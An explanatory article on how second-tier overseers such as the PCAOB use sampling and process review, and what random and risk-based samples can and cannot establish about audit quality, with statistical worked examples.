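# How second-tier overseers use sampling and process review, and how much assurance these give

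## Why second-tier reviewers examine only part of the work

A first-tier overseer examines some primary activity directly, as an accounting firm does when it audits a company's accounts. A second-tier overseer, or meta-overseer, examines the first-tier overseer, as an inspectorate does when it reviews how accounting firms carry out their audits. The same two tiers exist where one AI system judges another's output and people check some of those judgements. Second-tier overseers examine the first tier's procedures and a sample of its work, but rarely all of that work.

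The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects audit firms, publishes a good deal about how it does this. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A company's managers prepare financial statements, and an audit firm gathers evidence and signs an opinion on whether those statements are materially correct. At many larger companies, the firm also gives an opinion on internal controls over financial reporting, the routines that should keep error and fraud out of the accounts. PCAOB inspectors then review the audit firm.

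The PCAOB inspected 171 audit firms in 2024 and reviewed portions of more than 800 public company audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Each year it inspects every firm that issues audit reports for more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Only 14 of the 171 firms were on the annual cycle, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the market value of listed US companies.

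### How an inspection proceeds

How often inspectors visit a firm depends largely on the size of its practice. Accounting Today reports that 1,444 firms were registered with the PCAOB at the end of 2025, and that 863 of them neither audited public companies or broker-dealers nor played a substantial part in such audits. Among the rest, a firm on the three-year cycle can expect one visit per cycle. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors generally choose the audits the firm finished most recently, though they may also choose some from earlier years. Even so, inspectors will never see much of what such a firm signs between visits.

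Next the inspectors choose engagements, each of which is one firm's audit of one client. The firm has no say in the choice. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 engagements at this Big Four firm, generally audits of accounts for 2024. They chose 48 because of risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team that follows emerging topics. PwC's Canadian firm gives a better idea of the share of audits inspected. Canadian Accountant reports that the inspectors looked at seven audits there, while the firm was principal auditor of 58 public companies under PCAOB oversight and had a lesser role at 25 more. That is about one in eight of the 58, or one in twelve of all 83.

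Inspectors also read only part of each audit they choose, picking focus areas such as revenue or inventory. At PwC in 2025, the areas they chose most often across 64 audits were revenue (49 audits), business combinations (15), goodwill and intangible assets (13), inventory (12) and long-lived assets (8). Those five areas add up to 97 reviews, about one and a half per audit. The share of all audit work that inspectors examine is therefore the share of audits they choose multiplied by the share of each audit they read. If they had read a fifth of each of the seven Canadian audits (an invented fraction, for illustration), they would have covered about 2.4% of the work on the 58.

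The areas that inspectors usually skip also have deficiencies. Each year, PCAOB inspectors add some "non-traditional" focus areas, often simpler and more routine parts of an audit that they have seldom reviewed before. They found a deficiency in 10% of these areas in 2024, compared with 15% in 2023 and 14% in 2022.

For each focus area, the inspectors read the work papers, in which the firm documents what it did and concluded, and interview the people who did the audit. Most inspections take place within seven months of the audit report, after the firm has closed the file. The inspectors have that file and whatever the company has published, but no direct access to the company's managers or books. If the auditors never asked for a contract, the inspectors may notice that it is missing from the file, but they cannot read it.

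When something looks wrong, the inspectors first discuss it with the firm and may look at further documents. If they still see a potential deficiency, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in the inspection report. This exchange protects firms against mistaken findings. But readers of the report see only the concerns that remained after the firm's explanations, not how many the inspectors dropped, rightly or wrongly, because of them.

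The report sorts the remaining findings by type. Part I.A covers audits in which the Board believes the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards and rules, and Part I.C covers breaches of independence rules. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, which the PCAOB must by law keep confidential unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. The report identifies companies by letter ("Issuer A"), so investors cannot look up whether a company they own shares in had a badly supported audit.

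In a report dated June 2026, on accounts that mostly closed in 2024, the PCAOB placed six of the 64 PwC audits it reviewed in Part I.A. This does not necessarily mean that the six companies' accounts were false. Across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections, the PCAOB reviewed 185 PwC audits and placed 26 in Part I.A. In connection with those inspections, one company restated its accounts and one revised its report on internal controls. Another company restated its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' review. For most of the others, nobody outside the company can tell whether the accounts were false. Often the inspectors can't either, because they would need to see the company's books and have no access to them.

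The PCAOB warns that its reports "should not be understood to provide any assurance" that a firm's audits, or its clients' accounts, are free of deficiencies that the reports do not describe. The PwC report similarly cautions that the 64 audits are not a representative sample of the firm's work and that the findings concern only the portions that inspectors reviewed.

### Sampling, process review and their neighbours

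Sampling means examining some of the items that a first-tier overseer has handled in order to learn about more than those items. The choice of items can be random or can follow risk, and the difference matters a great deal for what anyone may conclude. Process review means examining the procedures, incentives and controls that produce the work instead of the work itself. In auditing, its object is the firm's quality-control system: the firm's own arrangements for staffing, accepting clients, supervising, monitoring and correcting its audits. (A new US standard for these systems takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the final approval that Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported in November.)

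PCAOB inspectors sample audits and review the firm's processes in the same visit. To review the processes, they may interview the firm's leaders and study how it pays, promotes and disciplines its partners, to see whether those decisions reward sound auditing or winning business. They may also compare their own conclusions about an audit with those of the firm's internal inspectors. Process review therefore still relies on sampling, since the inspectors read some partners' personnel files and some client-acceptance decisions, and use the faults they found in individual audits as evidence about the system.

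In re-performance, the reviewer does the work again from the original materials and compares the answers. PCAOB inspectors cannot re-perform a whole audit because they lack those materials, but they can repeat a particular calculation or test when the file contains what they need.

A party who dislikes a decision can appeal, and the appeal can overturn it. Inspectors, by contrast, choose which audit engagements to review. The PCAOB stresses that their findings do not come from an adjudicative process and do not determine anyone's legal liability. An audit opinion stands until the firm withdraws or revises it, whatever the inspectors write.

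Complaint handling also leaves the choice of cases to outsiders. A body that waits for complaints sees only the failures that someone noticed and had a reason to report. A poor audit of sound accounts harms no one that year and will probably draw no complaint. Sampling can select such an audit for review, which is a large part of the reason to sample even where a good complaints procedure exists.

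### The argument from requisite variety

The obvious reason inspectors examine only part of the work is cost. Another, more general argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave the argument its standard form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states that something can take.

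Ashby describes regulation with a table in which each row is a disturbance that may happen to the system, each column is a response open to the regulator, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a response, trying to keep the outcome the same, or at least acceptable, whatever the disturbance. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, then with r disturbances and c responses, the regulator cannot get the number of different outcomes below r/c.

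Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so c responses can produce it for at most c disturbances. Covering all r disturbances therefore takes at least r/c outcomes. With six disturbances and two responses, at least three outcomes remain, whatever the regulator does. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

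Applied to second-tier oversight, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To secure the right outcome in every case, a regulator needs as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment.
2. A second-tier overseer has far fewer responses available than the first tier has cases.
3. So a second-tier overseer cannot secure the right outcome in every case.

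The Canadian figures show how large the shortfall is. Suppose each of the 58 audits is either sound or defective, and someone must decide for each whether the opinion stands or the firm has to withdraw it. There are 2^58 possible patterns of sound and defective audits. Inspectors who look at seven audits can distinguish 2^7 = 128 patterns, so they can choose among at most 128 sets of decisions. Withdrawal is right for a defective audit and wrong for a sound one, so no set of decisions is right for two different patterns, and the condition on the columns holds. At least 2^58/2^7 = 2^51 patterns of right and wrong decisions therefore remain possible. The inspectors can correct the seven audits they read, but the other 51 stay as the firm left them. Real inspectors achieve less than this because they read only parts of the seven.

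The second premise concerns budgets, but a larger budget would only move the problem up one level. If a government funded an inspectorate as large as the audit profession to go through every engagement, the inspectors would be repeating the first-tier auditors' work. Anyone who doubted the auditors would have much the same reasons to doubt the inspectors, so someone would have to check the inspectors too.

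The first premise is more open to dispute, because it depends on how many of the disturbances need different treatment. Thirty audits that are defective for 30 unrelated reasons need 30 corrections, but if they are all defective because the firm's manual describes the wrong test for revenue, correcting one page may deal with them all. Ashby allowed for this in the same book, where a chapter on very large systems discusses disturbances that repeat. The case for process review rests on the hope that faults in auditing mostly have shared causes like this, which is an empirical claim that the mathematics does not support.

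The PCAOB is in a weaker position than Ashby's model suggests because it acts later. Ashby's regulator acts after the disturbance but before the outcome, like a thermostat that turns on the heating before the room gets cold. PCAOB inspectors arrive after the firm has signed its opinion and investors have relied on it. They can prompt the firm to repair that audit, but they can prevent problems only in later ones.

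### Living with the shortfall

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied Ashby's law to running organisations in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books. He argued that managers always have less variety than the operations they manage. To cope, they amplify their own variety, for instance by writing one rule that a thousand people follow, and attenuate the variety that reaches them by sampling, summarising or delegating, so that fewer states or cases need their attention. Every step of a PCAOB inspection is an attenuator in this sense. Attenuation happens even when nobody plans it, because overloaded managers fail to notice things, so Beer wanted organisations to design it deliberately.

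Beer saw a danger in relying on summaries, because those that reach management come mostly from the people whose work they describe. In Beer's model of an organisation, System 3 runs present operations as a whole, largely on the basis of such reports. Beer therefore gave it a supplementary channel for sporadic audits, called System 3* ("three star"), which bypasses the managers who normally report on operations. These audits examine a few places in great detail at irregular times to test whether the routine summaries can be trusted.

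The PCAOB's plans now point towards a similar approach. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026), Logothetis said that inspectors currently take a "non-statistical sample" of audits and infer from it the state of a firm's whole quality-control system. They do fairly little direct testing of the system. Logothetis wants inspectors to mainly examine the system and use individual audits to corroborate what they find. Inspectors would still review individual files, and firms should not be able to guess where they will look.

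Ashby's inequality still applies, so an overseer that cannot ensure a good outcome in every case must lower its goal, get someone else to supply the variety of responses it lacks, or reduce the number of disturbances.

An overseer that doesn't need a verdict on every audit usually aims to estimate a failure rate. For 58 audits there are 2^58 patterns of sound and defective, but only 59 possible numbers of defective audits, from none to 58. If the overseer only needs to know whether that number is above some limit, there are just two possibilities, and a modest sample can help to tell them apart. However, a rate does not identify the defective audits, and an investor who relied on one of them is not helped by most of the others being sound. The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected engagements with at least one Part I.A deficiency, which fell from 46% in 2023 to an estimated 39% in 2024.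 Because inspectors choose most engagements for their risk, this share can't simply be read as the rate among all audits.

Delegation draws on the variety of the firm, which has thousands of staff and full access to its own files. The second tier then has to check only that the firm's internal monitoring works. PCAOB staff take this quite far in discussion slides that the PCAOB (2026) posted on 24 August and the Board has not approved. They suggest that inspectors might rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own tests of its controls and repeat some of them, but would do all the testing themselves at a higher-risk firm. The weakness of delegation is that the overseer now depends on a summary by the body it oversees, which was Beer's worry. Logothetis gives the example of Adelphia, a cable company that collapsed in the early 2000s. As the authorities alleged, the audit firm's system correctly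 flagged the engagement as risky and assigned a special review partner to it, but this had no effective influence on the audit's outcome. An inspector who checked only whether the firm had a procedure for risky clients would have correctly found that it did.

The remaining approach is to change behaviour by threat. A firm that does not know which engagements the inspectors will open has a reason to do all of them properly, so the overseer can influence audits it will never see. In Ashby's terms, the disturbances become fewer while the regulator's responses stay the same. This is why the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* gives unpredictability as the purpose of the random selections. The threat works only if firms mind being caught, inspectors recognise poor work when they open the file, and firms can avoid poor work by trying harder. The last condition fails when an auditor honestly misunderstands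 an accounting rule.

### What Ashby's law leaves undecided

The law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can control outcomes. Much of what people want from a second tier, though, is knowledge, which a reviewer can gain without control. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters controls none of the votes but can still estimate the result of an election with many millions of voters. Similarly, an inspectorate might learn quite accurately how often a firm's audits fail without having any power over them. The law does not address how accurate such an estimate can be, which is a statistical question.

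The law also doesn't help reviewers decide which work to examine. Inspectors with time for seven audits out of 58 could choose them at random, take the seven largest clients, take the seven that look most dangerous, or let the firm nominate seven. Each method gives the same 128 distinguishable patterns. But the seven nominated by the firm would be almost worthless as evidence, and the other selections suit quite different purposes. Counting states also gives every state the same weight, so a defective audit of a shell company matters as much as one of a large bank. A sensible inspectorate would weight them differently, as the PCAOB does when it takes a company's market value into account in selecting audits.

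This argument shows that a second tier must leave things out, but not how much. That is still an open question for the PCAOB's own staff. Their slides give purely illustrative ranges of 10 to 25 ordinary engagement reviews a year at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus targeted selections. In the same slides, the staff ask the PCAOB's outside advisers whether protecting investors requires a minimum number of reviews per firm or a minimum percentage of its audits.

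## What a random sample can establish

A random sample of a firm's audits gives inspectors good evidence of how common bad audits are. It is good evidence of whether the firm has any at all only when they are fairly common, and it is almost no help in judging whether a particular audit that the inspectors did not open is sound.

Suppose a firm signs 1,000 audits in a year and inspectors review 64, drawn at random from the full list. Call an audit bad if a perfect inspector who read all of it would find a Part I.A deficiency. The 64 is the number of audits the PCAOB reviewed at each Big Four firm in 2025, but the 1,000 is an invented round number. *Letter to the Editors* (2022), in The CPA Journal, states that about 53 inspections per Big Four firm covered less than 17% of the public company reports for 2019, which implies a little over 300 reports per firm. The same arithmetic applies to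 any list of 1,000 items, including verdicts by an AI reviewer.

### How common bad audits are

If 100 of the firm's 1,000 audits are bad, a random sample of 64 will contain 6.4 bad ones on average, and more than 95% of such samples will contain between 2 and 11. Inspectors who estimate the firm's rate of bad audits from their sample will therefore usually get between 3% and 17%, when the true rate is 10%. This estimate is coarse, but it is enough to distinguish this firm from one where 40% of audits are bad.

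The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where p is the true rate of bad audits, n is the number inspected and N is the number the firm signed. N appears only in the last factor, which is close to 1 unless inspectors open a large share of the whole. In the example the margin is 7.11 percentage points. If the firm had signed a million audits, it would be 7.35 points. Each random draw has a 10% chance of picking a bad audit at either firm, so 64 draws vary by about the same amount. The sample size matters much more, but because of the square root, inspectors who want to halve the margin have to open about four times as many audits.

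Samples of 64 are too small for most comparisons between firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the PCAOB placed three of 64 Deloitte audits and eight of 64 KPMG audits in Part I.A in 2025. If these had been random samples, the 95% intervals would run from about 1% to 13% for Deloitte and from about 6% to 23% for KPMG. Two firms with the same underlying rate would show a gap at least this wide by chance more than one time in ten. The samples were also mostly not random. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns against treating inspection reports as overall rating tools.

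### Whether there are any bad audits

Vets have worked on this problem for a long time, because they often have to decide whether a herd or a shipment is free of a disease after testing some of the animals. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If d of N items are bad and inspectors open n at random, the chance that they open at least one bad item is

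1 − C(N − d, n)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If one of the 1,000 audits is bad, inspectors who open 64 at random have a 64/1,000, or 6.4%, chance of opening it. If ten are bad, the chance of missing them all is the product of ten fractions. The first bad audit is missed with probability 936/1,000, since 936 audits stay unopened. If it is missed, 935 of the other 999 audits are unopened, so the second is missed with probability 935/999, and so on down to 927/991 for the tenth. The product is 0.515, so the inspectors have a 48.5% chance of opening at least one of the ten bad audits.

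| Bad audits among 1,000 | Chance that 64 inspections catch at least one | Same, if inspectors recognise half the bad audits they open | Inspections needed for a 95% chance, with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 950 |
| 10 | 48.5% | 28% | 258 |
| 50 | 97% | 81% | 57 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 96% | 29 |

Common faults are easy to detect, and population size again makes little difference. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever in a population of 5,000 on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. The researchers needed 29 random samples to have a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 10% were infected. A reviewer would need the same number to have that chance of finding a bad audit if 100 in 1,000 were bad.

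A small random sample is unlikely to find rare faults. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad audit among 1,000, an inspectorate has to open 950 of them. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that being certain no case of infection exists would require testing every individual with a test that never errs.

### What a clean sample rules out

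Suppose the inspectors open 64 audits and find all of them sound. If the firm's true rate of bad audits is p, the chance of this is about (1 − p)^64. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. For a sample of n audits, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the cutoff is p ≈ 3/n.

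This is the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons for samples above 30. Some surgeons were claiming zero mortality based on short runs of operations. For a clean sample of 64 audits, the rule gives an upper limit of 4.7% bad audits. The exact calculation for a firm with 1,000 audits allows up to 44 bad ones, or about 4.5%. For a firm with 320 audits, nearer the size of a Big Four practice, it allows up to 13, or 4.1%.

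The 95% means that if 45 or more of the 1,000 audits were bad, fewer than one random sample in 20 would come out clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate of bad audits is below 4.5%, since that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the inspection.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Inspectors chose 12 of the 64 audits at random, and none of those 12 appear in Part I.A. All three audits in Part I.A were risk-based selections. Twelve is too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 22% on the share of audits inspectors would fault. This result is therefore consistent with a firm that almost never does a bad audit, and also with one where inspectors would fault a fifth of them.

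An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's 0.15% risk, but there was little reason to think the new agent was that much more dangerous. Winkler et al. started from the old agent's record, added the results from the 167 patients, and estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

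### Whether one unopened audit is sound

An investor who owns shares in a company usually cares about that company's audit. If inspectors did not open it, a clean sample of 64 others is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that few of the audit firm's audits are bad. But the sample is equally reassuring about each of the other 935 unopened audits, including any that are bad. The information that would distinguish this audit from the rest is in its own file.

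How much a clean sample should reassure the investor depends on what they assume beforehand. If they start by treating every possible rate of bad audits from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after a clean sample of 64, the chance that a given unopened audit is bad is about 1.5%. Another standard way to represent ignorance gives about 0.8%. In most problems such choices hardly affect the result, but Winkler and colleagues show that they matter a lot when the sample contains no bad cases. They advise using real prior knowledge, which for an audit might include how risky the client is and who led the work.

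Finding faults in the sample doesn't do much to fix the unopened files either. If six of the 64 sampled audits are bad and the firm repairs all six, the best estimate is that about 88 of the 936 unopened audits are also bad, and the inspectors do not know which ones.

### When inspectors make mistakes

The figures so far assume that inspectors recognise every bad audit they open. In practice, inspectors read only some areas of each file, so they can miss a fault without making any error of judgement. The miss rate is the share of the bad audits they examine that they pass. If it is one half, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad audits falls from 48.5% to about 28%, and inspectors would need to open nearly 520 audits to bring it back to 95%. At that miss rate, the true rate of bad audits could still be about 9% after a clean sample of 64.

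Inspectors can also fault sound work. Let m be the miss rate and f the share of sound audits that they wrongly fault. The rate they observe, q, is then on average

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* builds its survey calculations on this expression, written in terms of a test's sensitivity (1 − m) and specificity (1 − f). Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

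p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f).

If inspectors fault 5% of audits, miss half the bad ones and never fault a sound one, the true rate of bad audits is 10%. If they still miss half the bad ones but also fault 5% of sound audits, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce the observed 5%. With these error rates, the correction divides by 0.45 (1 − 0.5 − 0.05), which more than doubles the sampling error. The inspectorate also has to know the miss and false-alarm rates, which it usually estimates by giving inspectors files whose true condition is known.

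False alarms make a sample check least reliable where faults are rare. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* examines how a health authority might certify, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of people in a region have a tapeworm infection, using a test that wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. If the authority tested 100 people, it could certify the region only if no more than one tested positive, although it should expect about four false positives. A region with no infection would therefore pass only 8.7% of the time, compared with 93.2% if 7,500 people were tested.

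The same difficulty affects single cases. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000, and their best estimate of the false alarm rate was one in 14,000. Together, these figures gave her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Using the rule-of-three limit as a cautious false alarm rate would have lowered that to 1.8% and understated the danger to the child.

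An observed rate can also fall because the inspectors have changed. The number of EY audits in Part I.A fell from 18 of 64 inspected in 2024 to three of 64 in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance of so large a fall from random variation alone at one in 6,000, a figure that the AI model Claude calculated and the post's author checked. The calculation treats both years' selections as random, but even with that caveat, luck is a poor explanation for the fall.

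If false alarms are negligible, inspectors observe only the product p(1 − m). A better firm lowers p and a more lenient inspectorate raises m, and either change lowers the count, so the count can't show which one occurred. EY attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post's author suspects that the inspectorate was under pressure, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Leniency could explain the whole fall only if the PCAOB let through five of every six audits that it would have faulted a year earlier. That would be a drastic change, but a smaller one combined with some real improvement would fit the numbers just as well.

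### Audits that resemble one another

The detection formula assumes that inspectors draw each audit separately from the whole list. They might instead pick a few offices or partners and review several audits from each, which saves travel and time spent learning how a team works. But audits by the same partner tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a fourth audit from one partner usually adds less information than a first audit from another.

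Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard measure of this loss, the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Here b is the number of items taken from each cluster, and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. If audits within an office are no more alike than audits in general, ρ is 0 and clustering loses no precision. If all the audits within an office are the same, ρ is 1 and one audit per office would have been enough. Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

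Stevenson's example is a survey of donated cooking stoves, with about 75 households in each village and a ρ of 0.20. The design effect is 15.8, so the donor has to visit 96 villages, or about 7,200 households, to get as much information as about 460 separately drawn households would give. For the audit firm, suppose inspectors take eight audits from each of eight offices and ρ is again 0.20, an illustrative value. The design effect is then 2.4, and the 64 audits give as much information as about 27 drawn separately. If inspectors found no faults in the sample, the fault rate could still be as high as about 11%, compared with 4.5% if all 64 audits had been drawn separately.

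If inspectors do draw all 64 separately from the full list, the detection formula holds however the bad audits are distributed. Clustering can then help inspectors, because when one of a partner's audits turns out to be bad, that partner's other files are a sensible place to look next.

### Severity

The calculations so far count every bad audit equally, however serious its faults. The PCAOB's deficiency rate does the same, since an audit enters Part I.A whether the auditors tested one control too lightly or missed a large misstatement. PCAOB reports do, however, separate audits with a single deficiency from those with several, and put audits with an incorrect opinion in their own category. Of EY's 18 Part I.A audits in 2024, two led the firm to revise an opinion, and in one of those the company also restated its accounts.

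A sample that measures the overall rate of faults well can still miss the most serious one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 audits are bad, and 99 of them have harmless faults while one conceals a fraud. A random sample of 64 will give a reasonable estimate of the 10% rate, but 93.6% of the time it will not include the audit that conceals the fraud. Severe faults are usually rarer than faults in general, so estimating their rate requires a much larger sample.

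### The square-root rule

Many overseers set their sample size by convention. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of bodies that accredit certifiers, has a rule for certifying organisations with many similar sites, such as bank branches or franchise shops. These organisations must audit their own sites, so the certifier acts as a second-tier overseer. Under the 2023 version of the rule (IAF, 2023), the certifier's first audit must cover at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. Annual surveillance audits must cover at least 0.6 times the square root, and recertification audits must cover at least the full square root, or 0.8 times it if the management system has worked well. At least a quarter of the sampled sites must be chosen at random.

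An organisation with 1,000 sites would therefore get 32 visits at first and 19 in each surveillance year. If ten of its sites were bad and the certifier chose every site at random, the chance of visiting at least one bad site would be 28% with 32 visits and less than 18% with 19. IAF gives the example of a network with 1,700 local branches, of which the certifier visits 42. If the certifier chose all 42 at random and found none bad, up to 115 branches (about 7%) could still be bad. But only 11 of the 42 have to be chosen at random. Judging from those 11 alone, up to about 24% of branches could be bad even if none of the 11 were.

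The square-root rule also gives very uneven assurance. An organisation with 25 sites gets five visits, and if all five are clean, ten of the 25 sites could still be bad at the usual 95% confidence. One with 10,000 sites gets 100 visits, and a clean result limits the share of bad sites to about 3%. A certifier would need roughly the same number of visits for all but the smallest organisations to hold them to the same maximum fault rate, and would have to visit a fixed share of sites to catch a single bad one with a given probability. The rule achieves neither, because visits increase with the number of sites but less than proportionally.

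IAF's approach is partly justified because the certifier is judging one management system that all the sites share, and it also audits the head office that runs it. If a faulty head-office procedure affects half the sites, five random visits will miss it only about 3% of the time. IAF also requires the organisation to investigate whether a fault at one site affects others, and a single unresolved major fault blocks the certificate for all of them. These safeguards make sense for shared faults, but they do little about a single branch manager who falsifies records unless the certifier happens to visit that branch.

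Manufacturers use a variant of the rule, the square root plus one, to sample materials and finished goods. Pharmaceutical Technology (2009) defended it as statistically valid if users apply it with care, and noted that a US Food and Drug Administration manual recommends sampling the square root of the number of containers, with a minimum of 12 and a maximum of 36. *In Search of the √N + 1 Rule* describes an experiment that a consultant ran to show users that the variant did not suit their situations. He had met it often in over 25 years of practice and thought that people frequently used it incorrectly.

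The alternative is to decide first what fault rate would be tolerable and then use the rule of three to work out how many inspections are needed. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 clean random inspections, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300, or 258 at a firm with only 1,000 audits. The PCAOB staff's illustrative range of 10 to 25 ordinary reviews at a large, lower-risk firm looks small by this standard. Even if every review were random and came out clean, 25 reviews could not rule out a fault rate as high as 11%, and ten could not rule out one as high as 26%. So few reviews could be enough only if the inspectors had other good evidence that the firm's audits were sound.

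## Choosing what to inspect: random, risk-based and secret selection

An inspectorate can project a fault rate from a sample to a whole firm only if it chose the sample at random. At the largest US audit firms, the PCAOB randomly selects about a fifth of the audits it inspects. It chooses most of the others because they seem more likely to contain serious faults, for example because the client has just bought another company or holds assets that are hard to value. Risk-based selection finds more faults per inspection if inspectors judge risk well, but its results apply only to the audits they inspected.

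In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 audits, 100 look risky. Of these, 25 are bad, as are 50 of the other 900. Inspectors who use all 64 of their inspections on the risky group will find 16 bad audits on average, whereas 64 random draws from the full list would find about five. But inspectors who checked only the risky group would see a fault rate of 25%, when the firm's true rate is 7.5%, and would learn nothing about the 50 bad audits elsewhere.

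Inspectors who select only the audits they consider risky can't learn whether they judged risk correctly. Faults in those audits support their judgement only if faults are rarer in the rest, which they haven't inspected. An inspectorate that reviews only bank audits will find faults only in bank audits, however many there are in mining audits. So even an inspectorate that cares only about catching bad audits needs to select some audits at random, to check its judgement of risk.

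Inspectors can find many of the bad audits and still estimate the total fairly well if they give every audit a known chance of selection and make that chance higher for the risky ones. At the imaginary firm, they might draw 28 of the 100 risky audits at random and 36 of the other 900. Each risky audit in the sample then represents about 3.57 audits, and each of the others represents 25. If they find seven bad audits in the risky group and two in the rest, they would estimate 7 × 3.57 + 2 × 25, or 75 bad audits, which is the true number. On average they would open nearly twice as many bad audits as with a simple random sample of 64, and the margin of error would be only slightly wider (6.7 percentage points instead of 6.2). This works only if every audit has some chance of selection. Outsiders can't make such an estimate from the PCAOB's risk-based selections because they don't know each audit's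 chance of selection.

### The PCAOB's random and risk-based results

In December 2015, the PCAOB was considering whether to devote some inspections to randomly selected audits (Whitehouse, 2015). James Doty, then its chairman, asked whether this would "help us make better inferences about how pervasive audit deficiencies may be". The table shows how the share of inspected audits selected at random has changed since 2018 and compares the two kinds of selection. The 2018 and 2019 shares come from the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) by the Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' organisation, and the other figures come from PCAOB staff reports.

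| Inspection year | Random share of selections at annually inspected firms | Random selections in Part I.A | Risk-based selections in Part I.A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15% | – | – |
| 2019 | 22% | – | – |
| 2020 | 23% | – | – |
| 2021 | 39% | 19% | – |
| 2022 | 16–21% | 26% | 42% |
| 2023 | 16–21% | 39% | 40% (first published as 47%) |
| 2024 | 16–21% | 19% | 37% |

The share selected at random jumped in 2021 because staff wanted inspections to be less predictable and the effects of the pandemic were hard to predict, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2021 Inspection Observations* (2022). It fell back the next year. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* (June 2024) puts the share at nearly 40% "now", but that figure fits only 2021. At PwC, the random share was 19% in 2025.

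The deficiency rates are staff estimates, which the PCAOB published before it had finished all the inspection reports. Targeting seems to have worked well in 2024, when a risk-based inspection was about twice as likely as a random one to lead to a Part I.A deficiency. If 19% is the true rate at a firm with 1,000 audits, 190 of them are deficient. Fifty risk-based inspections would find 18 or 19 of those, compared with nine or ten for 50 random inspections.

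Judging by the later figures, targeting seems to have added almost nothing in 2023. Inspectors may have misjudged where the risks were, or the causes of bad audits may have had little to do with the client. Firms had blamed the earlier rise in deficiencies on remote work and a lack of in-person training, and a badly trained junior can work on a simple audit as well as a complicated one.

However, the random samples are small. The PCAOB reviewed 380 audits at annually inspected firms in 2021 and has somewhat enlarged the programme since. About a fifth are chosen at random, which is roughly 80 audits a year. With 80 random selections and 320 risk-based ones, the one-point gap for 2023 has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, so targeting might have been useless that year or might have raised the hit rate by as much as 13 points. The 18-point gap for 2024 has a margin of about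 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The deficiency rates for 2023 also differ between reports. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) gave 39% for random selections and 47% for risk-based ones, but the next year's edition changed the risk-based figure to 40%. The rate for all audits inspected in 2023 was 46%, which cannot be the average of groups at 39% and 40%. The later comparison must therefore leave out some audits with a higher rate, most likely those at smaller firms, where deficiencies are much more common. If so, the 47% and 40% figures cover different sets of audits, and the change was not simply a correction. The 16-point gap for 2022, reported in the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023), may then not be comparable with the later gaps.

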